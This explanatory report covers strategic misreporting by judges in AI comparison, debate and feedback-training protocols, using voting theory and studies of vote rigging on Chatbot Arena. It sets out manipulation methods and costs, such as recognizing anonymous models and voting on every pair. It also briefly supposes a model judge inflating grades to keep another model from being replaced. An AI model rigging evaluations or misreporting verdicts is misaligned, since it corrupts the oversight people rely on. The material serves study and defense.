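# Can judges in AI debate and comparison protocols be strategically manipulated?

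## Judges, reports and the rules that turn reports into outcomes

Debate and comparison protocols use verdicts to rank, train or oversee AI systems. A judge compares two answers, or follows an argument between two AI systems, and says which side did better. The verdict then helps determine a model's place on a leaderboard, how training changes the model, or whether to trust an answer. Developers rely on such verdicts because much of what people want from an AI system, such as a clear explanation or sensible advice, has no answer key.

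The judge is whoever gives the verdict, whether a volunteer on a website, a paid worker or another AI system. In all these protocols, the judge forms an opinion and submits a report, the verdict that the protocol records. A rule then combines the reports of many judges, or passes on the report of one, to produce an outcome. The judge can submit a report that doesn't match the opinion. A judge who cares about the outcome may gain by choosing the report for its effect, much as the supporter of a hopeless candidate votes for the less bad of the two front-runners.

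### Four protocols

An arena is a public site where users compare answers from two unnamed models and their votes produce a ranking. The best known is Arena, which began in 2023 at UC Berkeley as Chatbot Arena and later traded as LMArena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the voting process. The user types any prompt, the site draws two models and shows their answers side by side, and the user picks one or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The designers asked for comparisons instead of marks out of ten because thousands of strangers will not share a grading standard. The models' names appear only after the vote, and a keyword filter removes conversations that mention a model or its maker. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes on named models do not count towards the ranking, and users may vote as often as they like.

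Training from human feedback also starts with a comparison, in which a labeler, usually a paid worker, compares two answers from the model being trained. Labelers can't read everything the model will write, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers they prefer. The developer then adjusts the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. One labeler's report therefore affects answers to questions that the labeler never saw. There can also be few labelers. Chiang and colleagues list a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic with 338,704 conversations from 143 people, an average of nearly 2,400 each. Chiang and colleagues' own dataset averaged fewer than three conversations per user at the time.

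A model judge is a language model that compares answers. The developer gives it the question, the answers and some instructions, and it returns a verdict or a grade. This is far cheaper than hiring people. Model judges were also in use before the arenas. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post in which the research group LMSYS launched its site, mentions that the group had already used OpenAI's GPT-4 to evaluate a chat model it had built. Developers now use model judges to score benchmarks and to replace human labelers in training.

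Debate is a proposal for questions that are too hard for a person to judge unaided. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems state their answers to a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, and the paper suggests telling the judge that "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." In its example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali because it is warmer. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge did not have to think of passports, because each debater had a reason to raise whatever the other left out. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder for a debater than refuting a lie. The rules give the judge no payoff, and the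 mathematical version of the game treats the judge as a function that returns yes or no, with no personal or financial interest in the result.

### From votes to scores

Arenas turn votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that gives each contestant a single score. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Only the difference between the two scores affects the chance of winning, which is even when the scores are equal. The site chooses the scores that make the votes it received most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. When all pairs meet equally often, the resulting order is the same as under the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each rival a voter ranks below it and adds up the points across voters.

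The raw scores are small and unmemorable numbers, so arenas publish them on a scale modeled on the Elo ratings of chess players. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call the conversion "purely cosmetic". The code from Arena's notebook that bryanyzhu (2024), in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, walks through uses base 10, a scale of 400 and a starting value of 1000. With R_A and R_B for the published ratings, the formula becomes

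P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A is rated 100 points above B, A's expected win rate is 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), which is about 1/1.56, or 64%. A 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. Gaps near the top are much smaller. In a 2026 Arena listing, Anthropic's claude-fable-5-high had 1506 points and Meta's muse-spark-1.2 had 1500, which gives the leader an expected win rate of 51%. The same leader should win about 75% of the time against OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b, which had 1317 points.

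Under the same formula, false votes can widen the gap between two models. If A and B are the only models and A wins 64 of their 100 votes, A leads by 100 points. If five of B's supporters then switch and vote for A against their own opinion, the count becomes 69 to 31 and the lead grows to 139 points. With thousands of votes per model, the effect of five false votes would be too small to distinguish from noise, but it would have the same direction. On a full leaderboard, it would also reach other models' scores, because the site estimates all the scores together.

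At launch, Arena rated models with the ordinary chess procedure, which updates both ratings after every game by a multiple of the difference between the actual and expected results. This procedure gives recent games more weight, which suits chess players because they improve and decline. Arena dropped it in December 2023 on the grounds that most language models stay fixed and the full record of votes is available, so the order of the games need not matter. As a side effect, a burst of votes just before somebody looks at the leaderboard no longer gets extra weight. Arena also publishes the range of ranks each model could hold given the uncertainty in the scores, and the LMArena team has released its ranking code. This openness helps researchers check the leaderboard, but it equally helps anyone who wants to work out in advance what a batch of false votes would achieve.

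### Misreporting, and rules that leave no room for it

A misreport is a report that differs from the judge's real opinion because the judge prefers its consequences. A judge who presses the wrong button has not misreported, because they did not choose the report for its consequences.

Game theorists have a standard test for whether a rule invites misreports. A dominant strategy is a choice that serves a person at least as well as every alternative, whatever everybody else does. A rule is strategyproof if honesty is a dominant strategy for every judge, so that no judge can ever gain by misreporting. To put it in symbols, let t be the judge's real opinion, r any other report the judge might submit, s the reports of all the other judges, f the rule, and u the value that a judge with opinion t places on an outcome. The rule is strategyproof when

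u(f(t, s)) ≥ u(f(r, s)) for every t, r and s.

A familiar example is the sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Your bid affects whether you win but not the price you pay, so you may as well bid what the item is worth to you. If the winner paid their own bid, everyone would bid less than the item was worth to them and try to guess how much the others had lowered their bids.

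A rule fails the test if even one judge could gain by lying in just one configuration of votes, including one that no judge could recognize in practice. Failing therefore doesn't show how often such opportunities arise or how much a judge would need to know to find them.

Arena voters are asked which of two answers is better, but some may care which company comes first. Ordinary elections mostly avoid this problem because voters are asked which outcome they want. If a voter wants company X on top no matter how good its answers are, any rule under which a vote for X can help X will sometimes reward that voter for a false report. Changing how votes are counted can't remove this incentive without also ignoring honest votes for X. Voting theory is most useful for judges who sincerely want the ranking to match their own opinion and discover that exaggerating brings it closer. The available tools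 against partisan voters are hiding the names, catching false votes, paying for honesty and limiting how much any one judge's votes count.

### Four routes to the same wrong verdict

A verdict can go wrong in several ways, and it is easy to blame misreporting when the cause is something else. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. Answer A is two lines long and correct: avoid the combination, because it raises the risk of bleeding. The judge votes for Answer B, a well-formatted page which concludes that occasional use is fine.

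The judge may have made an error, such as misreading A or clicking on the wrong side. Random errors do limited harm when there are many votes. If 5% of voters click the wrong button, A's true win rate of 64% appears as about 63%, and A still ranks above B.

A judge can also be biased, for example by unknowingly giving credit to long answers with headings and bullet points. Collecting more votes does not average this bias out, since the new voters may share it. But it can be measurable, and Arena has added terms for an answer's style to the Bradley-Terry formula to separate the effect of presentation from the rest.

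In a third version, B cites a clinical trial that never took place, and the judge is fooled. The vote is an honest report of a false belief, so any manipulation is in the answer. Debate is a remedy for this because an opponent would have a strong reason to point out that the trial does not exist.

Finally, the judge may know that A is right but vote for B because they recognize B's style as that of a company whose shares they own. Of these cases, only this one is a misreport. An opponent's rebuttal would not change the vote, because the judge already knows that A is right. Training the judge to read more carefully would not help either, and might make them better at recognizing the company's style.

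All four judges leave the same record, one vote for B. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as a pattern across many votes or a test in which the experimenter changes what the judge stands to gain. Manipulation can also happen entirely outside the judges. If a provider (a company or group that enters a model on a leaderboard) influences which models the voters see, the result can be skewed even when every judge is honest and competent.

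### Who gains from a false report

The provider's own staff have the clearest motive. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena rankings when they launch a model, so even a small rise in rank is valuable. Fans of a company or of open-source models gain no money, but loyalty may be motive enough. Because the models' names are hidden, they must first guess which model wrote each answer.

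A labeler with political aims could gain more from each report. Someone who wants a model to speak well of a party or cause can mark the friendlier answer as better, and if the training works as designed, the model will show that lean in conversations with other people. A labeler paid per comparison can save time by choosing an answer without reading either one. This is a borderline case of misreporting, because the labeler is hiding the lack of an opinion rather than misstating one. It still belongs in this section because an incentive causes it, and a change in the payment could remove it.

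Claims that a judge gains from misreporting need more care when the judge is a model. A language model that grades an answer from a copy of itself, or from another model of the same family, may be biased toward it simply because the text resembles what it would have written. It would look more like misreporting if the grade rose when the judge's instructions mentioned that a low score would get the other model replaced. Researchers can test for that without settling whether a model wants anything.

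The judge of a debate may have a stake in the question. Irving and colleagues give "Should we interview Eve?" as a sample question, with Eve's résumé attached. A judge who is Eve's friend can pick whichever debater says yes as the winner, regardless of the arguments.

### The money behind the votes

False reports could be most profitable on Arena, because so much business now depends on its leaderboard. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the company raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Its valuation in January was $1.7 billion. Voters receive no wages; Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* describes them as getting free use of the models in exchange for their evaluations.

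The site had 4,700 votes after its first week in 2023 and about 240,000 by January 2024. In June 2026 its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, wrote in *$100M in eight months* that the total had passed 82 million. This volume offers some protection, because a handful of false votes is a smaller share of a larger total. But it offers less than the total suggests, because the votes are spread over hundreds of models and a new model starts with none.

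The same post announced that Arena's annualized revenue had passed $100 million. The money comes from selling AI companies and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users, a service launched in September 2025. Some of these customers are the providers whose models Arena ranks, although Angelopoulos calls the platform independent and the published ranking method applies to everyone. The Next Web reports that Arena competes for the same budgets as the firms that supply labelers for training. A false vote may therefore affect not only a model's public ranking but also the evidence that a developer buys when deciding how to change its next model.

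## Why a single comparison is safe and a ranking built from many is not

### Two options and a majority

Suppose five judges vote on which of two answers is better, the majority decides, and you are the fifth judge. If the other four split 4–0 or 3–1, your vote doesn't change the result. If they split 2–2, the answer you vote for wins. Voting for the answer you think is worse therefore never helps you if you want the better one to win. Honest voting is a dominant strategy for any judge who cares only which of the two wins, and you can follow it without knowing anything about the other judges.

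The argument works for any number of judges and for rules that require a larger majority, such as two thirds. It also holds when judges collude. Conitzer and Walsh point out in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that under majority rule, colluding voters do best by voting for the option they want, even if their votes carry different weights.

An arena voter also chooses between two answers, but the vote counts toward a ranking of hundreds of models. A voter who cares about that ranking is choosing among far more than two outcomes, so the argument that a single comparison is safe no longer applies.

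### What changes with a third option

Conitzer and Walsh give a small example, restated here with cuisines in place of letters. Three friends each vote for one cuisine, the most popular wins, and ties go to whichever comes first in the alphabet. The first friend votes for Indian and the second for Mexican. The third likes Thai best, then Mexican, then Indian. If the third friend votes honestly for Thai, the three cuisines tie and the group eats Indian, the third friend's last choice. The third friend can get Mexican, their second choice, by voting for it instead.

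Changing how the votes are counted does not remove the problem, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, as restated by Gibbard (1977) in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, covers every rule that takes a ranking of the options from each voter and selects a single winner without using chance. If at least three options can win, either some voter can manipulate the rule in some situation, or the rule has a dictator, a voter who always gets their first choice among the possible outcomes.

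The theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order. If the options lie along a line, like tax rates, and everyone prefers options nearer to their own favorite, choosing the median voter's favorite is strategyproof. Chatbots differ in accuracy, tone and length, so preferences among them are unlikely to fit on one line.

An Arena leaderboard is still open to strategic voting, even though voters never submit a ranking and the leaderboard lists many models instead of naming one winner. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved that only trivial procedures give every participant a dominant strategy whatever that participant wants. His result covers any procedure in which people choose from a list of possible actions, whether or not those actions are rankings. And for a voter who cares which model comes first, the top model is in effect a single winner.

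### The idea of the proof

One proof starts with two voters, Ann and Ben, and a strategyproof rule. If Ann's ballot is fixed, the outcomes Ben can bring about by changing his own ballot form his menu. Ben must always get his favorite outcome on the menu, because otherwise he would gain by submitting a ballot that produces it. A strategyproof rule must also pick any possible winner that both voters put first. Ann's first choice is therefore always on Ben's menu, since he can put it first too.

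Now suppose that Ann's first choice is x, and that Ben's menu contains x and y but not z. Let Ben rank z first and y second, so that he gets y. Let Ann's full ranking be x, then z, then y. She has ended up with her last choice. If she had falsely put z first, both ballots would have had z on top and z would have won, which she prefers to y. So Ann gains by lying, and the rule was not strategyproof after all. (The full proof shows that Ben's menu depends only on Ann's first choice, which is why the rest of her ranking can be anything.)

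Ben's menu must therefore contain either Ann's first choice alone, which makes Ann a dictator, or every possible outcome, which makes Ben one. A further step excludes rules that switch between these two cases depending on Ann's first choice, and induction extends the result to more voters. The contradiction requires a third option, z, that the menu leaves out. With only two options, a menu contains either one or both, so the argument does not apply.

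### Rules that use chance

Adding chance to a voting rule can make the result harder to predict, but it prevents manipulation only for a narrow class of rules. In his 1977 paper, Gibbard calls a rule strategyproof if no voter can ever improve the expected value of the result, as that voter judges it, by submitting a false ranking. He proves that every strategyproof rule is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either lets only one voter affect the result or allows only a fixed pair of options to win.

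Gibbard gives examples, which he calls unattractive. One is to draw a ballot from a hat and adopt its first choice. Another is to draw two options from a hat and decide between them by majority, using the rankings already collected. Under the second rule, a false ranking can change the result only by swinging the vote towards whichever of the two options the voter likes less. If a rule must also never choose an option that everybody ranks below some other option, the only ones left are lotteries over dictators, which pick one voter at random and adopt that voter's first choice. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extends the analysis of chance beyond ranked ballots.

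Drawing two options and voting between them is close to what an arena does each time somebody uses it. An arena that drew one pair of models, collected votes on that pair alone and declared the winner the best model overall would be strategyproof. It would also be a poor way to find the best model, since the second-worst model would come first whenever it was drawn against the worst. A real arena combines results from all the pairs, which again gives voters an opportunity to gain from false reports.

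### Why Bradley-Terry scores follow total wins

A little calculus shows that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores meet one condition for each model i:

wins of i = sum over all rivals j of n(i, j) × P(i beats j)

Here n(i, j) is the number of votes on the pair, and P is the chance of winning implied by the scores. So each model's expected number of wins under the fitted scores must equal its actual number of wins.

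Suppose every pair of models has the same number of votes, and model A has a higher score than model B. Then A has a better predicted chance than B against any third model, and a better than even chance against B itself, so A's predicted wins exceed B's. Since each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins, A also won more often than B, and ranking the models by score gives the same order as ranking them by total wins.

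If each voter judges every pair by one personal ranking, a model's total wins equal its Borda score, because it gets one win and one Borda point for every model a voter ranks below it.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the link to the Borda count holds even when voters have different tastes that no single set of scores could describe. Their proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly at random and a small penalty on extreme scores. They concluded that people whose comparisons train a model may have a reason to misreport, because the Borda count rewards some false ballots, as voting theorists have long known. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to such training.

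### Five voters and a false report

In an example with three models, five voters each compare every pair once, and a model gets one point for each comparison it wins. Three voters rank B over A over C, and two rank A over B over C. B gets 2 points from each of its three supporters and 1 from each of the other two voters, for a total of 8. A gets 1 point from each of B's supporters and 2 from each of its own, for a total of 7. C gets 0.

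The two A supporters now keep A on top but falsely report that C is better than B. B loses a point from each of them and drops to 6, while A still has 7.

| | Honest reports | After two false reports |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | B wins 3–2 | B wins 3–2 |
| A against C | A wins 5–0 | A wins 5–0 |
| B against C | B wins 5–0 | B wins 3–2 |
| Total wins | B 8, A 7, C 0 | A 7, B 6, C 2 |

A takes first place although no vote between A and B has changed, and B still beats every other option head to head in the falsified votes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failing of Borda-like methods, which can fail to choose an option that beats every rival. Here two voters caused the failure deliberately, and one of them acting alone would have produced a 7–7 tie.

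The Bradley-Terry scores reverse in the same way. With the honest votes, B leads A by 70 points on Arena's scale. C has no finite score because it never won. *Estimation of partial rankings from sparse, noisy comparisons* (2025) explains that best-fitting scores exist only if a chain of wins leads from every contestant to every other. A penalty on extreme scores, like the one in Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof, gives C a finite score without changing the order. With the false votes, all the scores are finite and A leads B by 53 points. The fitted model then predicts that A beats B 58% of the time, although A won only two of their five comparisons.

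B's supporters could respond with the same tactic and report C over A. The totals would then be 6 for B, 5 for C and 4 for A. B is first again, but C is now second, even though all five voters think it is the worst of the three models.

### Uneven sampling

Real arenas do not show every pair equally often. LMSYS described in 2024 how its site concentrated votes on models of similar strength, because those are the hardest to tell apart. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the site also changes its sampling weights as models are added and removed. The argument that scores follow total wins assumed that every pair is compared equally often. When pairs are compared unequally, ranking by score and ranking by total wins can give different orders.

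If voters behaved exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, any reasonable schedule of pairs would lead to the same scores given enough votes. Tactical votes do not fit the model, so the schedule can change the scores. Suppose the arena in the example collected ten times as many votes on A against B as on the other pairs, with the same 3–2 split. B would then lead by 54 points despite the false reports, because the direct comparisons would outweigh the votes involving C. Showing close rivals more often gives some protection against this tactic.

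The 2024 method removes much of that protection. It weights each vote by the inverse of the chance of drawing that pair, so a vote on a pair drawn half as often counts double. This is meant to reproduce the scores that even sampling would have given, and in the example it restores A's 53-point lead. The correction is sensible when the votes are honest, since a model's score shouldn't depend on how often the site shows each pair. But it brings the ranking closer to a Borda count, and it gives extra weight to votes on rarely shown pairs, such as a leading model against a very weak one. The ranking on a real arena matches a Borda count only roughly, but closely enough that Borda's weaknesses deserve attention.

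### Does it matter with millions of votes?

The theorem leaves open how often, and how easily, a voter could gain on a large public leaderboard.

A false report can backfire on a voter who misjudges the others. Suppose the two A supporters believe that everyone ranks C low, but two of the other voters rank B over C over A and the third ranks C over B over A. Honest reports would give B 7 points and the other two models 4 each. With the false reports, C wins with 6 points to B's 5, and the A supporters have helped elect their last choice. Conitzer and Walsh call the usual assumption that manipulators know all the other votes a rough approximation at best.

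On an arena, the assumption is fairly close to true. The leaderboard is public, so a supporter of A can see which models are just above A and which are hundreds of points behind. Promoting a model from near the bottom carries almost no risk that it will win. Voting is also continuous, so a voter can cast some votes, watch the scores and adjust.

The strategy is also fairly easy to work out. For the Borda count, one voter can find the best false ballot with a simple procedure. Finding the best pair of ballots for two voters is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, but Conitzer and Walsh report that a simple method of building the ballots one after another needs at most one more voter than the best possible plan. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler rule for arenas, in which voters choose their model if it appears and otherwise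 choose the worse of the two. They still have to guess which models wrote the answers.

A stronger reason not to worry is that one vote among millions rarely changes the result. Condorcet made this point in 1785, and Xia (2022) quantified it in *The Impact of a Coalition*. If n people vote, the chance that some group of B voters could gain by misreporting their preferences grows in proportion to B/√n, until the group is about as large as √n. This holds for many common rules, including the Borda count. For a single voter under Borda, the best earlier lower bound was of the order of 1/n^67, which is effectively zero. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (2012) shows that when a given group's size is a large enough fixed multiple of √n, it can almost always elect any candidate with a realistic chance of winning.

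The formula applies only loosely to Arena, because Xia's voters submit complete rankings while an arena vote covers one pair. Fleisig and colleagues put Arena's text leaderboard at more than 5 million votes, the square root of which is about 2,200. By the formula, a lone voter would have a chance of very roughly one in two thousand of changing the result, and a couple of thousand coordinated votes could be decisive. The square root also applies only when little more than luck separates the leaders. If one model is really better, its lead in votes grows in proportion to the number of votes, and so does the number of false votes needed to overturn it. In Fleisig and colleagues' simulations, which fit this second case, the required number grew roughly in line with the size of the dataset.

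The top of the leaderboard lies between these cases. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, report that in early 2026 the first-ranked model on Arena beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. This implies a gap of about 56 rating points over 19 places, or an average of 3 points per place, and a 3-point difference changes the expected win rate by less than half a percentage point. They also report that a pair of models typically has tens to hundreds of comparisons, and a single model has thousands to tens of thousands. A false vote's influence depends on those counts rather than on the millions of votes across the site.

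Many voters don't care about the ranking. They came for a free answer and vote because the site asks them to. Theorists model such people as slightly preferring honesty when their vote doesn't affect the result, which seems about right for most arena users. Their votes dilute the false votes of A's supporters but don't cancel them, because the false votes all push a model's score the same way, while honest disagreements push it in both directions.

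Arena allows repeated voting, which further weakens the appeal to large numbers because one determined supporter can cast as many votes as a whole group. Ordinary voting theory gives each person one ballot, but Conitzer and Walsh describe a 2008 result by Conitzer on rules under which nobody ever gains by voting more than once. The result allows even fewer rules than Gibbard's theorem on rules that use chance, and none of them is very appealing even when all preferences lie along a line.

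The five-voter trick also helps a manipulator whose favored model, A, rarely appears. Fleisig and colleagues count about 300 models on the live site. If Arena drew pairs evenly, A would appear in only one draw in 150, and a supporter who could only vote for A directly would waste nearly all their time. But Arena calculates the ranking from all votes together, so a vote against one of A's close rivals helps A even when A is not on the screen. Each such vote affects A's position less than a direct vote, but there are many more chances to cast one.

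Tactical voting is easier to defend in elections than on leaderboards. Some political theorists see nothing wrong with it, since the voters are only trying to get a result they can live with. But an election exists to settle on something for the people who vote in it, whereas a leaderboard is supposed to measure how good the models are, and most of the people who rely on it had no part in the vote. Conitzer and Walsh also point out that once people vote tactically, nobody can tell from the record how popular an option really was, which is a particular problem for a leaderboard. In the five-voter example, the falsified record shows two people preferring C to B when both actually prefer B to C.

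## False votes on public leaderboards: how many are needed and how they are caught

Voting theory shows that false votes can move a model up a leaderboard, but gives only a rough idea of how many are needed. To get specific numbers, researchers simulate the manipulation on a copy of Arena's records. They add false votes to those cast by real users, recalculate the scores and check where a chosen model ranks. This doesn't affect the live leaderboard, but it omits most of what the site does to catch and delete false votes.

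Researchers can often identify which model wrote an anonymous answer, with accuracy ranging from below 50% to above 95% depending on the model and the study. Most of the simulations assume that the manipulator can do this, so their results are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

### What it costs to move a model

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed figures for the top of the leaderboard. The team included some of Arena's developers, who supplied the simulation software. The records contained 1,670,250 votes from 477,322 users.

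The simulated manipulator wants to raise or lower one model, the target. They send a prompt, look at the two answers, and vote only if one of them seems to come from the target, which they recognize correctly 95% of the time. Interactions, meaning all the prompts they send, are therefore counted separately from votes, meaning the false verdicts they submit.

Lifting the second-placed model to first took 696 votes and 45,000 interactions. Lifting the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes and 206,000 interactions. Interactions far outnumber votes because the target is one of 129 models and appears in only about one pair in 65 if the site draws pairs evenly.

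Most moves of a single place took fewer than 1,000 votes. The two exceptions in the top five were both between third and fourth place. Moving the third-placed model down to fourth took 3,125 votes, and moving the fourth-placed model up to third took 1,236. The third-placed model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, had 77,509 votes, about four times as many as the model behind it, and each new vote changes a score less when the score is based on that many. The gap in score between third and fourth was probably also wider than the gap between fourth and fifth, since the fifth-placed model needed only 322 votes to reach fourth.

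Low-ranked models were easier to move. The last-place model, which had 2,443 votes, rose four places with 381 false votes. On average, low-ranked models needed about 30% as many false votes as high-ranked ones for a similar move.

The 3,127 false votes that took a model from fifth to first were only 0.2% of all the votes on record, but they were equal to 6.6% of that model's own 47,703 votes. For the model in last place, the false votes needed were equal to 16% of its own votes.

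### Voting on every pair

The manipulator in this simulation votes in only a small fraction of their interactions. They could vote on every pair, since votes between other models also affect the target model's ranking. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps. Their manipulator can vote on every comparison the site offers, so their vote totals correspond to Huang and colleagues' interaction counts, not vote counts.

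Min and colleagues also used about 1.7 million of Arena's votes. They treated 90% as the existing record and used the rest to simulate honest users voting alongside the manipulator. In the version easiest for the manipulator, the name of every model is known. With 20,000 comparisons, voting only on pairs that contained the target model raised it by about 4 places on average, while voting on every pair raised it by about 10.

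The team then tested harder conditions, using a target that started in 92nd place. When the manipulator voted on every pair but could not recognize the models in half of them, the target still rose 4 to 6 places. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by only about one place. Even when the site never showed the target, it rose 5 or 6 places through votes on other models.

Min and colleagues report that hundreds of false votes can be enough to improve a model's rank. That is believable for the middle of the leaderboard, where many models have nearly equal scores, but their main experiments used 20,000. Their targets were also mostly small, older open models such as Vicuna-7B, so the result doesn't show how many false votes a model would need to reach first place.

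In a more realistic trial with 25 models and about 23,000 votes, the manipulator had to work out the models' names instead of being given them. A manipulator with the full voting record gained 5 places on average, while one with only the published scores gained 3. Publishing vote data therefore makes each false vote more effective. Correcting the scores for answer length did not help much, as the manipulator still gained about 4 places on average.

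### Smaller leaderboards and the effect of size

Fleisig and colleagues ran their voting experiments on a much smaller set of just over 100,000 votes and 55 models, about the size of Arena's separate leaderboards for code and search. They allowed at most 10,000 false votes. The best strategy raised one model by 20 places, lifted 23 of the 55 models by more than ten places, and moved eight models into the top five. Every model below second place could rise by at least one place. The simpler rule of voting for the weaker model whenever the target is absent raised no model by more than 15 places, but it moved 15 models into the top five.

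Moving a model up two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes. The number of rivals within 50 points above a model best predicted how far it could climb. A small gain in score can lift a model past several rivals if they are just above it, but may not change its rank if the next rival is far ahead.

The team also repeated the experiment on datasets from a quarter to twice the original size. The same percentage of false votes produced about the same rise, so the number of false votes needed for a given rise grows roughly in proportion to the leaderboard's size.

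The three studies' estimates of what manipulation takes range from hundreds of votes to hundreds of thousands. The estimates differ less when they all count comparisons, including the ones on which the manipulator didn't vote.

| Study | Honest votes on record | Move | Comparisons needed | Share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1.67 million | Second to first | 45,000 | 2.7% |
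| Huang and colleagues | 1.67 million | Fifth to first | 206,000 | 12% |
| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | About 10 places, below the top | 20,000 | About 1% |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | 2 to 3 places | Under 2,000 | Under 2% |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | Up to 20 places | Up to 10,000 | Up to 10% |

A manipulator who can recognize the models therefore needs to make only a few percent as many comparisons as are already on record to gain a few places. On Arena's text leaderboard, which has 5 million votes, closing a gap between first and second place as large as the one in Huang and colleagues' data would take around 135,000 comparisons. At 30 seconds each, that is more than 1,100 hours of work, or about seven months of a full-time job. A lone fan won't do that by hand, but a script or a few hundred people working together could.

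### New models are the easiest to move

Those totals are for models that already have tens of thousands of votes. Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site lists a new model once its rating has stabilized, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more.

Suppose a new model has won 500 of 1,000 votes against rivals of equal strength. Fifty false votes in its favor would bring its record to 550 of 1,050 and raise its score by about 17 points. Near the top of the leaderboard, where neighbors were about 3 points apart in early 2026, that would move it up five or six places. The same fifty votes would raise the score of a model with 30,000 votes by about half a point.

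The first days after a launch are also when journalists and customers are most likely to look at the leaderboard. With 1,000 votes, a model's score is uncertain by about 22 points in either direction. Arena publishes a range of possible ranks that shows the model's position isn't settled, which offers some protection, but only to readers who check the range as well as the rank.

More honest votes would dilute the false ones, and Arena has tended to collect honest votes quickly. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, an April 2026 version of the policy, lists increased sampling of new and leading models as a possible adjustment. This would bring in honest votes on a new model faster, but it would also show the model more often to a manipulator who is waiting for it.

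### Careless votes

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that if 10% of votes are poor, models can move by up to 5 places on the leaderboard. Poor votes include those from apathetic users, who have no reason to vote carefully and may press a button without reading the answers, and those from hostile users, who want to promote a particular model.

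Voters who choose at random, like voters who click the wrong button by mistake, narrow every gap in score but on average leave the order unchanged. Models change places only if their scores were close enough for chance to reorder them, or if some models get more such voters than others.

Suppose models A and B are equally good, but a tenth of the votes come from A's supporters, who always choose A. A's win rate rises from 50% to 55%, which gives it a 35-point lead. Collecting more votes from the same mix of voters would not remove this lead.

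Careless voting may be more common than deliberate manipulation, because it requires no plan and no knowledge of the models. A careless voter may use a shortcut, such as picking the longer answer, instead of choosing at random. This shortcut favors particular models, even though the voter doesn't care which one wins.

### Rankings that depend on a few votes

Researchers have also looked for the smallest change to the voting record that would put a different model on top. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing two votes from one set of Arena data was enough to move the lead from one version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to another. The set held 57,477 votes, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*.

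In both deleted votes, the model that took over the lead had lost to a far weaker one. One user wanted help packaging Python code and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13b. The other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV and preferred the answer from StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Nothing suggests either vote was false, since weak models sometimes give the better answer.

Upsets like these affect the scores a lot because the best-fitting scores must make each model's expected number of wins equal its actual number. If a strong model has a 95% chance of beating a weak one, a win puts it only 0.05 wins ahead of expectations, while a loss puts it 0.95 behind. The strong model therefore needs 19 such wins to make up for one loss.

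Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, tested other kinds of change on an Arena dataset of the same size. Changing the top model took five deletions by their method, three well-chosen reversals or nine added votes. By contrast, 30 changes chosen at random barely affected the overall ranking, so occasional honest mistakes pose little threat.

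Sports rankings are also fragile when the top competitors are close. In records of 109,892 basketball games, reversing 15 results was enough to change which NBA team ranked first. The top ranking in MT-Bench, a small set of 3,355 expert comparisons of language models, was more robust and took 46 reversals to change.

These numbers measure how narrow a lead is, not how easily a voter could overturn it. A voter can't delete other people's votes, and on Arena they can't choose which two models they will see. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also ran tests in which the manipulator had to take comparisons as they came. Moving a model into or out of a chosen top group took about 74 votes on average across their seven datasets, compared with 92 for Min and colleagues' method. Most of these datasets were far smaller than Arena's main leaderboard, and they stopped each run after 120 comparisons.

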